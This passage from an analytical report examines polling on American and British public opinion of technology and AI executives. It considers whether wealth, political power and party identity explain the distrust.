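The 2024 poll also shows how easily opinion of a little-known leader can shift. After the first ratings, interviewers read out criticisms of each executive and asked voters to rate the executives again. Pichai's unfavourable share rose 16 points, from 44 to 60 per cent, after voters heard that critics accused Google of deleting evidence and blocking Christian advertisers. Zuckerberg's rose only 5 points, although the accusations against him concerned harm to children. Voters heard nothing in the executives' favour, so the poll can't show how they would react to ordinary news coverage.

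People who are just learning about a leader may judge them more harshly than people who already know them. Alvarez and colleagues found that men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic, and that people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with no more than a high-school education. Gallup's poll showed that women also have less confidence than men in technology companies. If Amodei becomes better known, many of the people forming a first opinion of him will be women, so his near-even rating may not last.

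A leader can become fairly well known without most people turning against him. In April 2026 more Americans liked than disliked Huang, although 45 per cent didn't know who he was. Huang sells chips, so this may not hold for leaders who run a social network or a chatbot.

The ratings are more reliable than the sponsor's obvious interest in the results might suggest. The full questionnaire is public, and in both years respondents rated the leaders first, before any criticism or loaded question could influence them. One loaded question in 2025 was about a tax to make technology companies "pay their fair share". However, the sample is small, and another pollster found much less hostility to Bezos in the same month.

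### Ratings since 2020

Several of these leaders were popular six years ago. In Lambert's *Controversy aside, Amazon’s Jeff Bezos was actually a pretty popular CEO* (2021), Cook and Nadella each had a net favourability of +41, Bezos had +29 and Zuckerberg −14. SurveyMonkey surveyed 1,276 adults on 25 and 26 June 2020, and Fortune published the figures in February 2021. The survey took place during the early-pandemic jump in confidence in institutions, so any fall since then starts from an unusually high point.

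Comparing the older figures with Public Policy Polling's results for June 2025 suggests that ratings fell by 55 points for Cook, 74 for Bezos and 45 for Zuckerberg. Some of that difference comes from the change of pollster. SurveyMonkey surveyed adults, whereas Public Policy Polling surveyed registered voters, and the two may have handled "don't know" answers differently.

Bezos's ratings show how much results can differ between pollsters. In June 2025 his rating was −45 with Public Policy Polling but −28 in YouGov's *Favorability of Public Figures* (2025), which surveyed 1,112 adult citizens online. The results still differ when people with no opinion are left out, with 33 per cent of the rest favourable in YouGov's survey and 25 per cent in Public Policy Polling's. His fall since 2020 is 57 points using YouGov's figure and 74 using Public Policy Polling's. A difference of this kind is too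 small to account for the whole decline, but it leaves the size of the decline uncertain by well over 10 points.

Polls taken at almost the same time can give different results. Around the start of February 2025, two-thirds of Americans had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*, compared with 56 per cent in a YouGov poll for The Economist, reported in International Business Times' *Mark Zuckerberg Only Person With An Unfavorable Rating Worse Than Elon Musk*. For Musk, the figure was 54 per cent in Pew's poll and 49 per cent in YouGov's. Part of the reason may be that few of Pew's respondents went without an opinion. Pew found that 42 per cent viewed Musk favourably, which leaves only 4 per cent who gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable view.

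Musk's ratings are the easiest to follow over time because several pollsters have asked about him repeatedly. RMG Research's polls of registered voters put his net score at +2 in November 2024, −3 in February 2025, +2 in June 2025 and −6 in June 2026 (Napolitan News Service, *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters*, 2026). YouGov's polls of adult citizens put it much lower, at −18 in November 2025 (*People and groups in the news*, 2025) and −20 in January 2026 (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026).

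Musk's rating fell 8 points in a year in RMG's polls, which is about the most that chance alone would normally produce between two samples of that size. Comparing RMG's June 2025 result with YouGov's from November would make the fall look much larger, at 20 points in five months. His national rating also averages together Republicans, most of whom like him, and Democrats, most of whom don't.

Nadella's +41 is not closely comparable with his result in the 2026 CNBC poll, in which 65 per cent of young adults distrusted him. CNBC asked a different question of a different age group and apparently required respondents to answer.

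### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britons like Musk much less than Americans do. In January 2025 YouGov found that 71 per cent of Britons viewed him unfavourably and 20 per cent favourably. In its American poll in early February, which is reasonably comparable because the same company ran both, 49 per cent viewed him unfavourably. The British unfavourable share had risen from 64 per cent in November, and the share with a very unfavourable view had risen by 14 points to 55 per cent, according to *British public opinion more negative of Elon Musk after recent interventions* (2025). Shortly before the January poll, Musk had said that the minister Jess Phillips belonged in prison for refusing a national inquiry into child sexual exploitation in Oldham.

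Musk is also unpopular across party lines in Britain. HuffPost UK's *UK Voters From Across The Political Spectrum Feel The Same* reports that 93 per cent of Labour voters and 81 per cent of Conservative voters viewed him unfavourably by March 2025. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, had been the exception in January, when they gave him a net score of +7. That score fell to −22 in March, after he said he no longer supported Nigel Farage as the party's leader.

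Musk's standing in Britain was still low in 2026. YouGov put his fame there at 97 per cent and his popularity at 23 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the United States in May. Zuckerberg was more popular in Britain, at 33 per cent. Popularity scores don't count the people who dislike someone, so more Britons could dislike Zuckerberg than his score suggests.

Comparable British ratings of Altman are hard to find, and so are recent ratings of any of the three in continental Europe, where surveys tend to ask about the technology instead. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust* cites a survey for the European Commission in which 66 per cent of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates and 84 per cent wanted careful management of AI and robots. The article relies on CNBC's poll of young Americans for opinions of the executives.

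## Does the leaders' wealth explain the distrust?

Wealth explains part of the distrust, mainly because most Americans think great wealth buys political power. Few object to great wealth itself, and they like some billionaires a good deal.

The claim that people distrust technology leaders for being so rich can mean three things. Some people may think it wrong for anyone to have billions of dollars. Others may accept large fortunes but believe that these leaders got theirs through luck, privilege or unscrupulous dealing. Still others may object only that the leaders can use their money to sway elections and governments. A leader who gave away his fortune but kept control of his company would satisfy people who object to the fortune itself, but not those who object to his power.

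### Great wealth as such

*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 8,937 members of Pew's probability panel. Only 18 per cent said that being extremely rich, "for example, having billions of dollars", is morally wrong. Another 18 per cent called it morally acceptable, and 63 per cent said it isn't a moral issue. In a companion survey that spring, 16 per cent of Americans said drinking alcohol is morally wrong, and 29 per cent said the same of gambling.

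Young adults are more critical of extreme wealth than older adults. A third of people aged 18 to 29 called it wrong, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, 11 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 10 per cent of those 65 and over. The same pattern appears within each party, so young people's lean towards the Democrats doesn't fully explain it.

Moral objections to wealth could therefore account for some of the distrust in CNBC's poll of young adults, but not all of it. At least 65 per cent of respondents distrusted each leader. Even if everyone who thinks extreme wealth is immoral distrusted all nine leaders, about half of the distrust would still need another explanation.

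Pew's question may miss some objections related to wealth. Slow Boring's *The real problem with billionaires*, a commentary on the survey, argues that lavish spending and huge inheritances are hard to justify when the world has such pressing needs. Someone who agrees might still say that being rich is not in itself a moral issue.

Other wordings produce quite different answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views about billionaires have grown somewhat more negative since 2020* (2021) found that in July 2021, 29 per cent of Americans said it was bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more, 15 per cent said it was good and 55 per cent said neither. The Harris Poll's *Americans & Billionaires Survey* (2024) found that 61 per cent chose "I look up to billionaires" over "I despise billionaires", but it didn't offer a neutral answer, which most people chose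 in Pew's survey.

Moral objections are mild in other countries too. Trager and Atari (2025), in *The immorality of too much money*, asked 4,351 people in 20 countries whether it is morally wrong to have too much money, on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 5 (extremely wrong). Every country's average fell between "not wrong at all" and "moderately wrong", even though the phrase "too much" already suggests something wrong. Disapproval was strongest in Russia, Switzerland and Ireland and weakest in Peru, Argentina and Mexico. Most countries had only about 205 respondents, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

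Trager and Atari also measured people's moral values and found that a belief in equality best predicted disapproval of wealth. Among people in the same country, those who scored one standard deviation higher on equality (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread) scored about 0.33 standard deviations higher on condemning wealth, after allowing for politics, religion and other values. Part of this link comes from overlap between the two measures, because several of the equality questions are about economic inequality.

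Concern with purity, meaning cleanliness of body and spirit, had a much weaker link of 0.07. In a follow-up study of 315 Americans, people who cared a lot about purity also disapproved of having too much of other things, even knowledge and happiness. So a few people may find a vast fortune distasteful in the way that gluttony is. Better conduct by a technology leader would do little to remove that objection, but the link is too weak to explain much of the distrust.

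Wealth can also reduce trust among people who don't think it immoral. The fullest evidence comes from YouGov's *Billionaires* (2026), which surveyed 1,097 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 9 and 14 March. It found that 73 per cent agreed that "at some level of extreme wealth, money inevitably corrupts", while 14 per cent disagreed. Someone who believes this can doubt Jeff Bezos's integrity without blaming him for being rich, because she expects a person with his fortune to find it harder than most people to stick to his principles.

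Only 6 per cent of the same respondents thought billionaires more likely than other Americans to behave ethically, while 51 per cent thought them less likely and 30 per cent about as likely. The answers on caring about other people were almost identical. The 73 per cent figure is probably somewhat inflated, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them. The questions about ethics and caring don't have that problem, since they offered "more likely" and "less likely" side by side.

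### Liked and disliked billionaires

Wealth alone does not explain the distrust, because people have a much better opinion of some billionaires than of others. YouGov asked about 13 of them in the same survey. The last column excludes people who answered "don't know".

| Billionaire | Main source of the fortune | Favourable | Unfavourable | Don't know | Favourable, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
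| Warren Buffett | Investment | 50% | 25% | 26% | 67% |
| MacKenzie Scott | Amazon, as Bezos's former wife | 24% | 13% | 62% | 65% |
| Melinda Gates | Microsoft, as Bill Gates's former wife | 45% | 25% | 30% | 64% |
| Mark Cuban | Internet broadcasting | 38% | 29% | 33% | 57% |
| Oprah Winfrey | Television | 43% | 47% | 11% | 48% |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | 37% | 53% | 10% | 41% |
| Michael Bloomberg | Financial data | 24% | 36% | 40% | 40% |
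| Bill Gates | Microsoft | 34% | 55% | 10% | 38% |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle, a software company | 13% | 26% | 60% | 33% |
| George Soros | Investment | 19% | 39% | 42% | 33% |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 25% | 56% | 19% | 31% |
| Charles Koch | Oil and manufacturing | 14% | 34% | 53% | 29% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 24% | 61% | 14% | 28% |

Everyone in the table is a billionaire, so that alone can't explain why most people with an opinion of Buffett like him while most people with an opinion of Zuckerberg don't. The size of the fortune doesn't explain it either. Buffett is more popular than Winfrey, although he has well over $100 billion and she has only a few billion. In CNBC's poll, young adults trusted Altman and Musk about equally, although Musk is hundreds of times richer.

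People may not know how large the biggest fortunes are. *Selective insensitivity to income held by the richest* reports that people consistently underestimate the incomes of the top 1 per cent, even when paid for accurate answers. If they misjudge wealth in the same way, public opinion of a leader is unlikely to depend on whether the leader has $200 billion or $800 billion.

The ratings do not rule out an effect of wealth. Wealth might lower every billionaire's rating by the same amount, and a comparison among billionaires would not reveal that. To detect such an effect, a researcher would have to describe the same executive to two random groups, mention his fortune to only one, and compare how much each group trusts him.

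Technology can't be the whole explanation either. Koch and Soros made their money in other industries and are about as unpopular as Bezos. The fortunes of MacKenzie Scott and Melinda Gates came from Amazon and Microsoft, yet most people who have an opinion of them view them favorably.

The popular billionaires differ from the three technology leaders in several other ways. Buffett was 95 at the time of the survey and had just handed over the running of his company, so he may seem less of a threat than a man in mid-career. But Melinda Gates is about the same age as Bezos and far more popular.

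Buffett and Melinda Gates are also less well known than Musk or Zuckerberg, and their ratings might worsen if more people formed an opinion of them, but not by enough to close the gap. If everyone without an opinion of Buffett came to dislike him, 50 per cent would still view him favourably and about 51 per cent unfavourably. In the same scenario, Melinda Gates would have a favourable rating of 45 per cent, compared with Musk's 37.

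Giving money away may help, since Buffett, Scott and Melinda Gates are all known for it. But Bill Gates has given away tens of billions of dollars, and 55 per cent of Americans still view him unfavourably. He has also had years of bad publicity over his meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which he has called a mistake, and over false rumours about his work on vaccines.

In Napolitan News Service's *Who Does More Good* (2026), 42 per cent of registered voters thought government programmes do more good than billionaires who give to charity, while 40 per cent disagreed. The promise by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their wealth may therefore improve Amodei's reputation less than one might expect.

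The ratings track politics more closely than age, visibility or charitable giving. Buffett and Soros were born in the same month, both grew rich by investing and both have given away huge sums. But Buffett's share of favourable opinions is about twice that of Soros, who is best known for funding liberal causes and has been a target of conservative campaigns for decades. Koch is known for funding conservative and libertarian causes. Musk worked in the Trump administration, and opinion of him divides sharply by party. Cuban is an exception. He campaigned for Kamala Harris in 2024, but more people like him than dislike him. The comparison covers only 13 people, who differ in many ways, so the ratings can suggest that politics matters but can't show how much.

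Young adults distinguish much less than older people between popular and unpopular billionaires. Among people aged 65 and over, 75 per cent viewed Buffett favourably and 26 per cent Zuckerberg. Among those aged 18 to 29, 30 per cent viewed each man favourably, though more viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably (48 per cent, compared with 29 for Buffett). We would expect this smaller contrast if more young people object to great wealth itself. But 42 per cent of the young adults had no opinion of Buffett, and some of those who rated him may have known only that he is rich.

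### How the fortune was made

In YouGov's survey, 36 per cent of Americans agreed that most billionaires deserve the money they have and 44 per cent disagreed. When asked why some people are richer than others, 42 per cent said a privileged background matters more than hard work, 15 per cent said the opposite, and 31 per cent said the two matter equally. Sixty-one per cent thought that billionaires usually don't pay all the tax they owe, and 10 per cent thought the same of average Americans.

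In YouGov's *Billionaires* (2025), a survey conducted that February, 29 per cent thought billionaires were more likely than other Americans to work hard. Thirteen months later, the figure had fallen to 22 per cent, a drop slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

Valero (2021), in *Redistribution and beliefs about the source of income inequality*, cites surveys and laboratory experiments in which people supported redistribution more when they thought income came from luck than when they thought it came from work. According to *Where Does the Money Come From?*, people tend to see wealth as unfair if they attribute it to corruption, lobbying, luck or inheritance, and as fair if they attribute it to ambition or perseverance.

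But people can distrust someone even if they think that person's fortune was fairly earned. The popularity of Scott and Melinda Gates also counts against the idea that people distrust leaders because they doubt the leaders earned their money. Neither woman ran the company that made her rich, yet both are much more popular than the men who did. Scott's rating is weak evidence, though, because 62 per cent of respondents had no opinion of her.

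In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu (2002) asked Americans how competent and warm society considers various groups, including the rich, the elderly and the poor. Respondents said society saw the rich as competent but cold. Across the groups, those with high status seemed more competent, and those who seemed to compete with everyone else for resources seemed less warm.

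Competence and warmth roughly correspond to ability and benevolence in the model by Mayer and his colleagues. The stereotype of the rich therefore resembles the public's opinion of technology leaders in Pew's 2019 survey, where people rated the leaders well for their products and poorly for caring about people. People may be applying a general view of the rich to these leaders. However, Fiske and her colleagues asked people how society sees each group, which helps them to be frank but doesn't measure their own opinions.

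YouGov's 2026 results match the "cold" half of the stereotype better than the "competent" half. In the poll, 53 per cent thought billionaires less likely than others to care about people. Only 27 per cent thought them more creative than other Americans, while 19 per cent thought them less creative. More people thought them less hard-working (31 per cent) than more hard-working (22 per cent). YouGov didn't ask about intelligence or business skill, on which billionaires might have scored better.

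People also seem to judge one rich person more kindly than the rich in general. Walker, Tepper and Gilovich (2021) compared how people reacted to inequality when it was described through one successful individual or through a group at the top. Their abstract, reproduced in Lewis's *Achievement Unlocked* (2021), proposes that focusing on wealthy individuals weakens support for redistribution by changing what people believe about the source of the wealth. One of the studies, with 201 respondents, found very different opinions depending on the description, according to Progressive Charlestown's *How inequality is expressed matters for policy views* (2021). Walker explained that people tend to see talent and hard work when they look at one person at the top. People were also less likely to support a wealth tax when they thought about a specific rich person than about the top 1 per cent.

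This effect should help technology leaders, whom news reports nearly always present as individuals. Yet most Americans dislike Zuckerberg and Bezos, who are among the most familiar rich individuals in the world. The effect may be too small to outweigh what people know about these men. It may also apply only to whether a person deserves his money, which Walker and his colleagues studied, and not to whether others would trust him with power.

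### The power that wealth brings

Americans agree much more about the power of the rich than about whether wealth is immoral or undeserved. In YouGov's March survey, 83 per cent thought billionaires more likely than other people to have political influence, up from 77 per cent in February 2025. Seventy-seven per cent, including a majority of Republicans, said the rich have too much political power, and only 11 per cent said they don't.

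In YouGov's *What Money Buys* (2025), respondents judged how far money can buy each of 20 things. Political influence ranked highest, with 60 per cent saying money can buy it to a great extent. Good morals ranked lowest, with 80 per cent saying money can't buy them at all. Anyone who holds both views has a reason to be wary of billionaires, because wealth would give them unusual power but no better morals to guide their use of it.

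The belief has some basis in fact. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the charity Oxfam that 100 billionaire families supplied one in six dollars spent by all candidates, parties and committees in the 2024 American elections. Oxfam also estimates that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than less wealthy people to hold political office. These figures show unusual access to politics, but not how often the money changed an election result or a law.

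Envy probably does not explain all of this concern, because many rich people share it. Patriotic Millionaires, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the wealthy, published a poll of 3,900 people in G20 countries with more than $1 million in assets, excluding their homes. In the poll, 77 per cent thought that extremely wealthy individuals buy political influence, and 62 per cent called extreme wealth a threat to democracy. However, the group has an interest in the result, and millionaires can envy billionaires.

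Comparing technology executives with other groups helps show whether people object to the executives' power in particular. YouGov's *Power of Groups* (2026) surveyed 2,170 adult citizens in May about 40 groups in American society.

| Group | Has a lot of political power | Has a lot of economic power | Should have less power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 75% | 81% | 62% |
| Hollywood executives | 26% | 34% | 56% |
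| Chief executives | 50% | 61% | 55% |
| Technology executives | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Bankers | 35% | 51% | 49% |
| Men | 50% | 45% | 38% |

About half of Americans want technology executives to have less power, and only 13 per cent want them to have more. YouGov found little difference between the parties on this question. But even more people want billionaires, and chief executives in general, to have less power. The results give no sign of special resentment of technology executives' power, and fit better with a general objection to powerful rich people, including the men who run AI companies.

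Perceived power doesn't explain everything either. Half of the public thinks men have a lot of political power, and the same share thinks so of chief executives, but far fewer people want men to have less power than want chief executives to have less. Only 26 per cent think Hollywood executives have a lot of political power, yet 56 per cent want them to have less. People seem to object to power mainly when they already distrust or dislike whoever holds it. Some of the objection to technology leaders' power may therefore result from distrust rather than cause it.

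A July poll found even wider concern about technology companies. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports that 71 per cent of adults thought large technology companies and their chief executives have too much power, while 2 per cent thought they have too little. YouGov interviewed 1,275 people for the Little Tech Association, a new trade group of about 200 smaller technology companies. The group, whose founding members include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp, wants limits on the power of its members' largest competitors.

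The association's interest is a reason for caution, but the general finding is credible because surveys by Pew, and others that YouGov ran for itself, support it. The exact figure deserves less weight because it covers companies and chief executives together. A respondent who worried only about Google's control of online search would count as worried about Pichai too. YouGov's May survey asked about technology executives alone, and 49 per cent wanted them to have less power. Respondents could also say that the executives' power should stay the same, and 22 per cent did.

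The July poll also shows that people can like AI but distrust those who control it. Some 72 per cent of respondents had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users reported a positive experience. Yet fewer than one in five respondents trusted large technology companies to manage AI's development and deployment.

### The argument from oligarchy

The journalist Josh Marshall has suggested that opposition to AI is partly opposition to the power of the very rich. In Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, he starts from polls that show hostility to AI across ages and political opinions, which surprised him. He points out that a very small number of people, many of them worth over $100 billion, are making the main decisions about a technology that they say will disrupt everything. The public therefore faces enormous changes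 that it didn't choose, led by people whose lives are nothing like its own. Marshall wonders whether AI has become a symbol of a society run by and for such people.

If Marshall is right, technology leaders' wealth and power make people hostile to AI, and a good safety record would not remove that hostility. His argument would also explain how someone can use a chatbot every day and still resent the AI industry. But he offers it as a question, and concedes that a logical explanation has "at best a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment".

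The polls could look much the same for other reasons. Marshall himself lists fears about jobs, energy prices, the environment and human extinction, and people could have all of these fears no matter who owned the companies. Distrust of billionaires and distrust of AI are both widespread, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. If distrust of billionaires did cause distrust of AI, people who think the rich have too much power should at least be more opposed to AI than others of the same age, party and income. YouGov's published results on billionaires don't include a question about AI, so they can't be used to check this.

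An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could describe the same AI system, with the same benefits and expected job losses, to two random groups. One group would read that a company controlled by a billionaire runs it, and the other that a public body or a worker-owned company does. With 1,500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be under 4 points. If opposition were 20 points lower in the second group, that would strongly support Marshall. If it were about the same in both, people's main objection would be to the technology or its effects.

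The Little Tech Association's poll hints that ownership is not the only problem. According to Axios, nearly half of the respondents didn't trust any of the listed institutions to manage AI, and the list included small businesses, local officials and Congress. If people mainly objected to control by a few very rich men, many of them should be willing to trust someone else with it.

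## Does party identity explain the distrust?

Party identity explains most of the disagreement about Elon Musk, some of it about Jeff Bezos and rather little about Mark Zuckerberg. It predicts which Americans dislike a technology leader better than it explains why so many do.

YouGov's March 2026 survey on billionaires breaks down its ratings by party. The partisan gap in the table is the percentage of Republicans with a favourable view minus the percentage of Democrats with one.

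| Leader | Favourable, Republicans | Favourable, Democrats | Partisan gap | Unfavourable, Republicans | Unfavourable, independents | Unfavourable, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 76% | 11% | 65 points | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| Bezos | 41% | 15% | 26 points | 42% | 55% | 72% |
| Zuckerberg | 35% | 21% | 14 points | 51% | 61% | 72% |
| Larry Ellison | 22% | 9% | 13 points | 15% | 28% | 36% |
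| Bill Gates | 37% | 42% | −5 points | 57% | 58% | 51% |

Party is a good predictor of a person's opinion of Musk. Zuckerberg is different because the most common opinion of him is unfavourable in both parties, and half of Republicans dislike him. Republicans split almost evenly on Bezos. Most people in both parties had no opinion of Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, so the small gap between the parties in his ratings means little.

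After weighting, the margin of error for each gap is about 9 points, because the sample included only about 350 Democrats and 295 Republicans. Zuckerberg's gap is therefore probably real, but it could be as small as 5 points.

A larger survey that used a probability panel gave similar results a year earlier. Pew Research Center asked 5,086 adults about Musk and Zuckerberg between 27 January and 2 February 2025, just after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. It found that 73 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats viewed Musk favourably, a gap of 61 points. For Zuckerberg the figures were 34 and 17 per cent, a gap of 17 points. Six in ten Republicans viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of liberal Democrats.

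Party identity is a weaker predictor of views of Musk among younger people. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent of Republicans under 30 had an unfavourable view of him, compared with 16 per cent of Republicans aged 50 and over. How much Democrats liked him didn't vary with age. The distrust of Musk in CNBC's poll of 18- to 34-year-olds therefore probably doesn't come only from Democrats.

### How Musk became a partisan figure

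Musk was once much less divisive. He had given money to candidates of both parties and said he had voted for Joe Biden. *Elon Musk Loses Luster With the Left Amid His GOP Flirtations*, a polling article from 2022, when he was trying to buy Twitter, describes the start of the change. Musk announced that he had voted for a Republican for the first time, signalled support for the Florida governor Ron DeSantis for president, and promised to lift Twitter's ban on Trump. He later spent about $200 million on Trump's 2024 campaign, and in early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's project to cut federal spending.

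A set of poll results published by The Dispatch (2025) follows his ratings over the same years.

| Date | Favourable, Republicans | Favourable, independents | Favourable, Democrats | Partisan gap | Favourable, everyone | Unfavourable, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 63% | 43% | 31% | 32 points | 46% | 26% |
| October 2022 | 55% | 45% | 27% | 28 points | 41% | 35% |
| January 2023 | 64% | 43% | 18% | 46 points | 41% | 40% |
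| November 2024 | 79% | 40% | 15% | 64 points | 46% | 43% |
| February 2025 | 75% | 36% | 13% | 62 points | 43% | 50% |

The partisan gap in views of Musk grew by 30 points in three years, nearly doubling, while the share of all respondents who liked him fell by only 3 points. The overall share therefore doesn't show the change. The file doesn't include the pollster's name or the sample sizes, so the smaller movements may be noise, but the change in the gap is far too large to be noise.

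Views of Musk changed most among Democrats. The share with an unfavourable view rose 45 points, from 37 to 82 per cent. The favourable share fell by only 18 points, while the share who had no opinion or had never heard of him fell by 27, from 32 to 5 per cent. More than half of the rise in unfavourable views therefore corresponds to a fall in the share without an opinion. Many Democrats seem to have formed a view of Musk only after he became a political figure.

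Musk's months in government made him less popular mainly among Democrats and independents. Morning Consult (2025), which polls about 2,000 registered voters each week, found that his unfavourable share rose from 71 to 83 per cent among Democrats after the November 2024 election, and from 48 to 59 per cent among independents. It rose only modestly among Republicans. The polling centre AP-NORC, which uses a probability panel, reported in *Most say Musk has too much influence amid concerns over reductions* (2025) that Republicans' opinion of him held steady between January and April 2025, while Democrats and independents became more negative.

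Musk's national rating kept falling after he left government. *How popular is Elon Musk?*, a Silver Bulletin polling average that gives more weight to more reliable polls, put his net favourability at −7.9 in March 2025 and −18.6 a year later. The average is more useful here than any single poll, because two polls from around the end of February 2026 put him at −6 and −27.

### Party cues and the quarrel with Trump

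In political science, a "party cue" is a signal of which side a person or proposal is on. Most voters can't assess Musk's plans for AI, but a voter who sees him on a stage with Trump can use her opinion of Trump as a shortcut. If she likes Trump, she may infer that Musk shares her values, and if she doesn't, she may infer the opposite. This shortcut can be reasonable, because a man's allies are some evidence of how he will use power.

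A wide partisan gap doesn't prove that party cues cause the distrust, however. A Democrat who values federal agencies could dislike the man who is cutting them without any cue from the party. Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving randomly assigned groups the same information about a person and changing only which party he appears to support.

The nearest real event to such an experiment came in June 2025, when Musk and Trump fell out in public. Musk's companies and his work on AI were much the same as the week before, but he was no longer on Trump's side. Between YouGov's polls for The Economist from just before and just after the quarrel, Musk's favourable share among Republicans fell from 76 to 67 per cent and his unfavourable share rose from 18 to 28 per cent, according to The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud*. About 80 per cent of Democrats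 already disliked him, and their opinion did not change after the quarrel, according to Townhall's *Here's How Musk's Feud With Trump Affected His Favorability Rating Among Republicans* (2025). In a separate weekly poll, Morning Consult (2025) also found that the fall in his ratings came mainly from Republican voters.

AP-NORC's polls were less clear. The share of Republicans with a very favourable view of Musk fell from 38 per cent in April to 26 per cent in June (Value the Markets, *Republican enthusiasm for Musk cools after his feud with Trump*), but Democrats' hostility also eased. In both months, 57 per cent of all adults disliked him (AP-NORC, *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla*, 2025).

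These results fit the idea of party cues, but they also suggest that cues have limited effect on people who already know a leader well. Two-thirds of Republicans still liked Musk after Trump had turned on him, and the 9-point fall was small compared with the partisan gap of about 65 points. Most Democrats still disliked Musk, even though he had quarrelled with a president they also disliked. Some of the Republican fall may have had other causes. Musk had called Trump's tax and budget bill "a disgusting abomination" and backed calls for his impeachment, and a Republican could object to either on the merits.

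By March 2026, 76 per cent of Republicans again viewed Musk favourably in YouGov's polling, the same share as before the quarrel. But liking him didn't mean following him. When Musk proposed a third party in July 2025, YouGov found that only 11 per cent of Americans would consider supporting it.

Musk has since moved away from Trump again. Barrow (2026), in *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand after Republicans' midterm election*, reports that Musk spent more than $400 million on Trump-aligned candidates in the November 2026 elections, which the Republicans lost heavily. Musk then said he was "not MAGA" (Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement) and felt foolish about spending the money. Palantir's Alex Karp, who had called his company "anti-woke", said the same month that he had been a Democrat all his life.

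If party cues alone determined trust, Democrats should warm to both men. The first signs were discouraging for Musk. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego replied, "You are still getting a subpoena." All the party ratings above predate these statements, so Musk's support among Republicans may now be lower.

### Company reputations

Views of OpenAI have also become more partisan, although the evidence concerns the company and not Sam Altman. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, Republicans gave OpenAI a score 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and Musk's social network X also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies and OpenAI 68th.

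Harris builds the ranking in two steps (The Harris Poll, 2026). In December 2025, it asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad, made the list. In February and March 2026, each of the 18,523 people in a second sample rated two companies they said they knew, judging each on six aspects of reputation. Harris then combined the answers into one score per company.

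Harris has people rate only companies they know, so no one is forced to give an opinion on an obscure one. But this means the people who rate a young company such as Anthropic are better informed about AI than the average American.

About 325 people rated each company, perhaps 110 from each party. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for a partisan gap is about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap would be well outside that margin. The widening since 2024 has a larger margin, about 7 points, and would be well outside it too. Anthropic's true gap could easily be 5 points in either direction.

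Press coverage has drawn more from these figures than they can support. A 12-point difference between two average scores doesn't show that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, as The Washington Times (2026) wrote. The same article notes that Anthropic entered the ranking only in 2026. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, called it the one AI company that hadn't shifted to the right, but there is no earlier score to show whether it shifted. Anthropic's open conflict with the Trump administration early in the year over military and surveillance uses of its models might have pleased Democrats and annoyed Republicans, but a single score can't show whether it did.

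### Confidence in AI changes sides

Opinion of AI itself has undergone a similar partisan change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a series of surveys on how confident people are that AI will act in the public interest.

| | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |
| All adults | About 46% | 46% |

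Democrats went from 11 points more confident than Republicans to 12 points less confident, and the total hardly moved. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 30 per cent of the sample, the remaining 40 per cent must have had this level of confidence in 2026:

(46 − 0.3 × 44 − 0.3 × 56) / 0.4 = 40 per cent

The same calculation for 2024 gives 39 per cent. So people outside the two parties were probably less confident than the average partisan in both years, and their opinion barely changed.

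Party cues explain this reversal better than developments in AI do. Better products should have raised confidence among supporters of both parties, and scandals or job losses should have lowered it among both, though perhaps not equally. Neither would easily move the two groups in opposite directions by almost the same amount. Control of the White House changed between the surveys, and the new president embraced AI. Confidence in government oversight shows a similar partisan pattern. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. By February 2026, Pew Research Center described Democrats' greater scepticism of the government's ability to regulate AI as a shift from earlier surveys.

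The Rutgers researchers questioned 5,154 volunteers online and weighted them by age, education and several other traits, but not by party or past vote. Some of the 23-point swing could come from different kinds of Democrats and Republicans joining the sample, or from people changing party, but those effects would have to be large to produce all of it.

Despite the reversal, most Democrats (62 per cent) and most Republicans (57 per cent) in the same survey wanted strict regulation of AI.

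### What each side objects to

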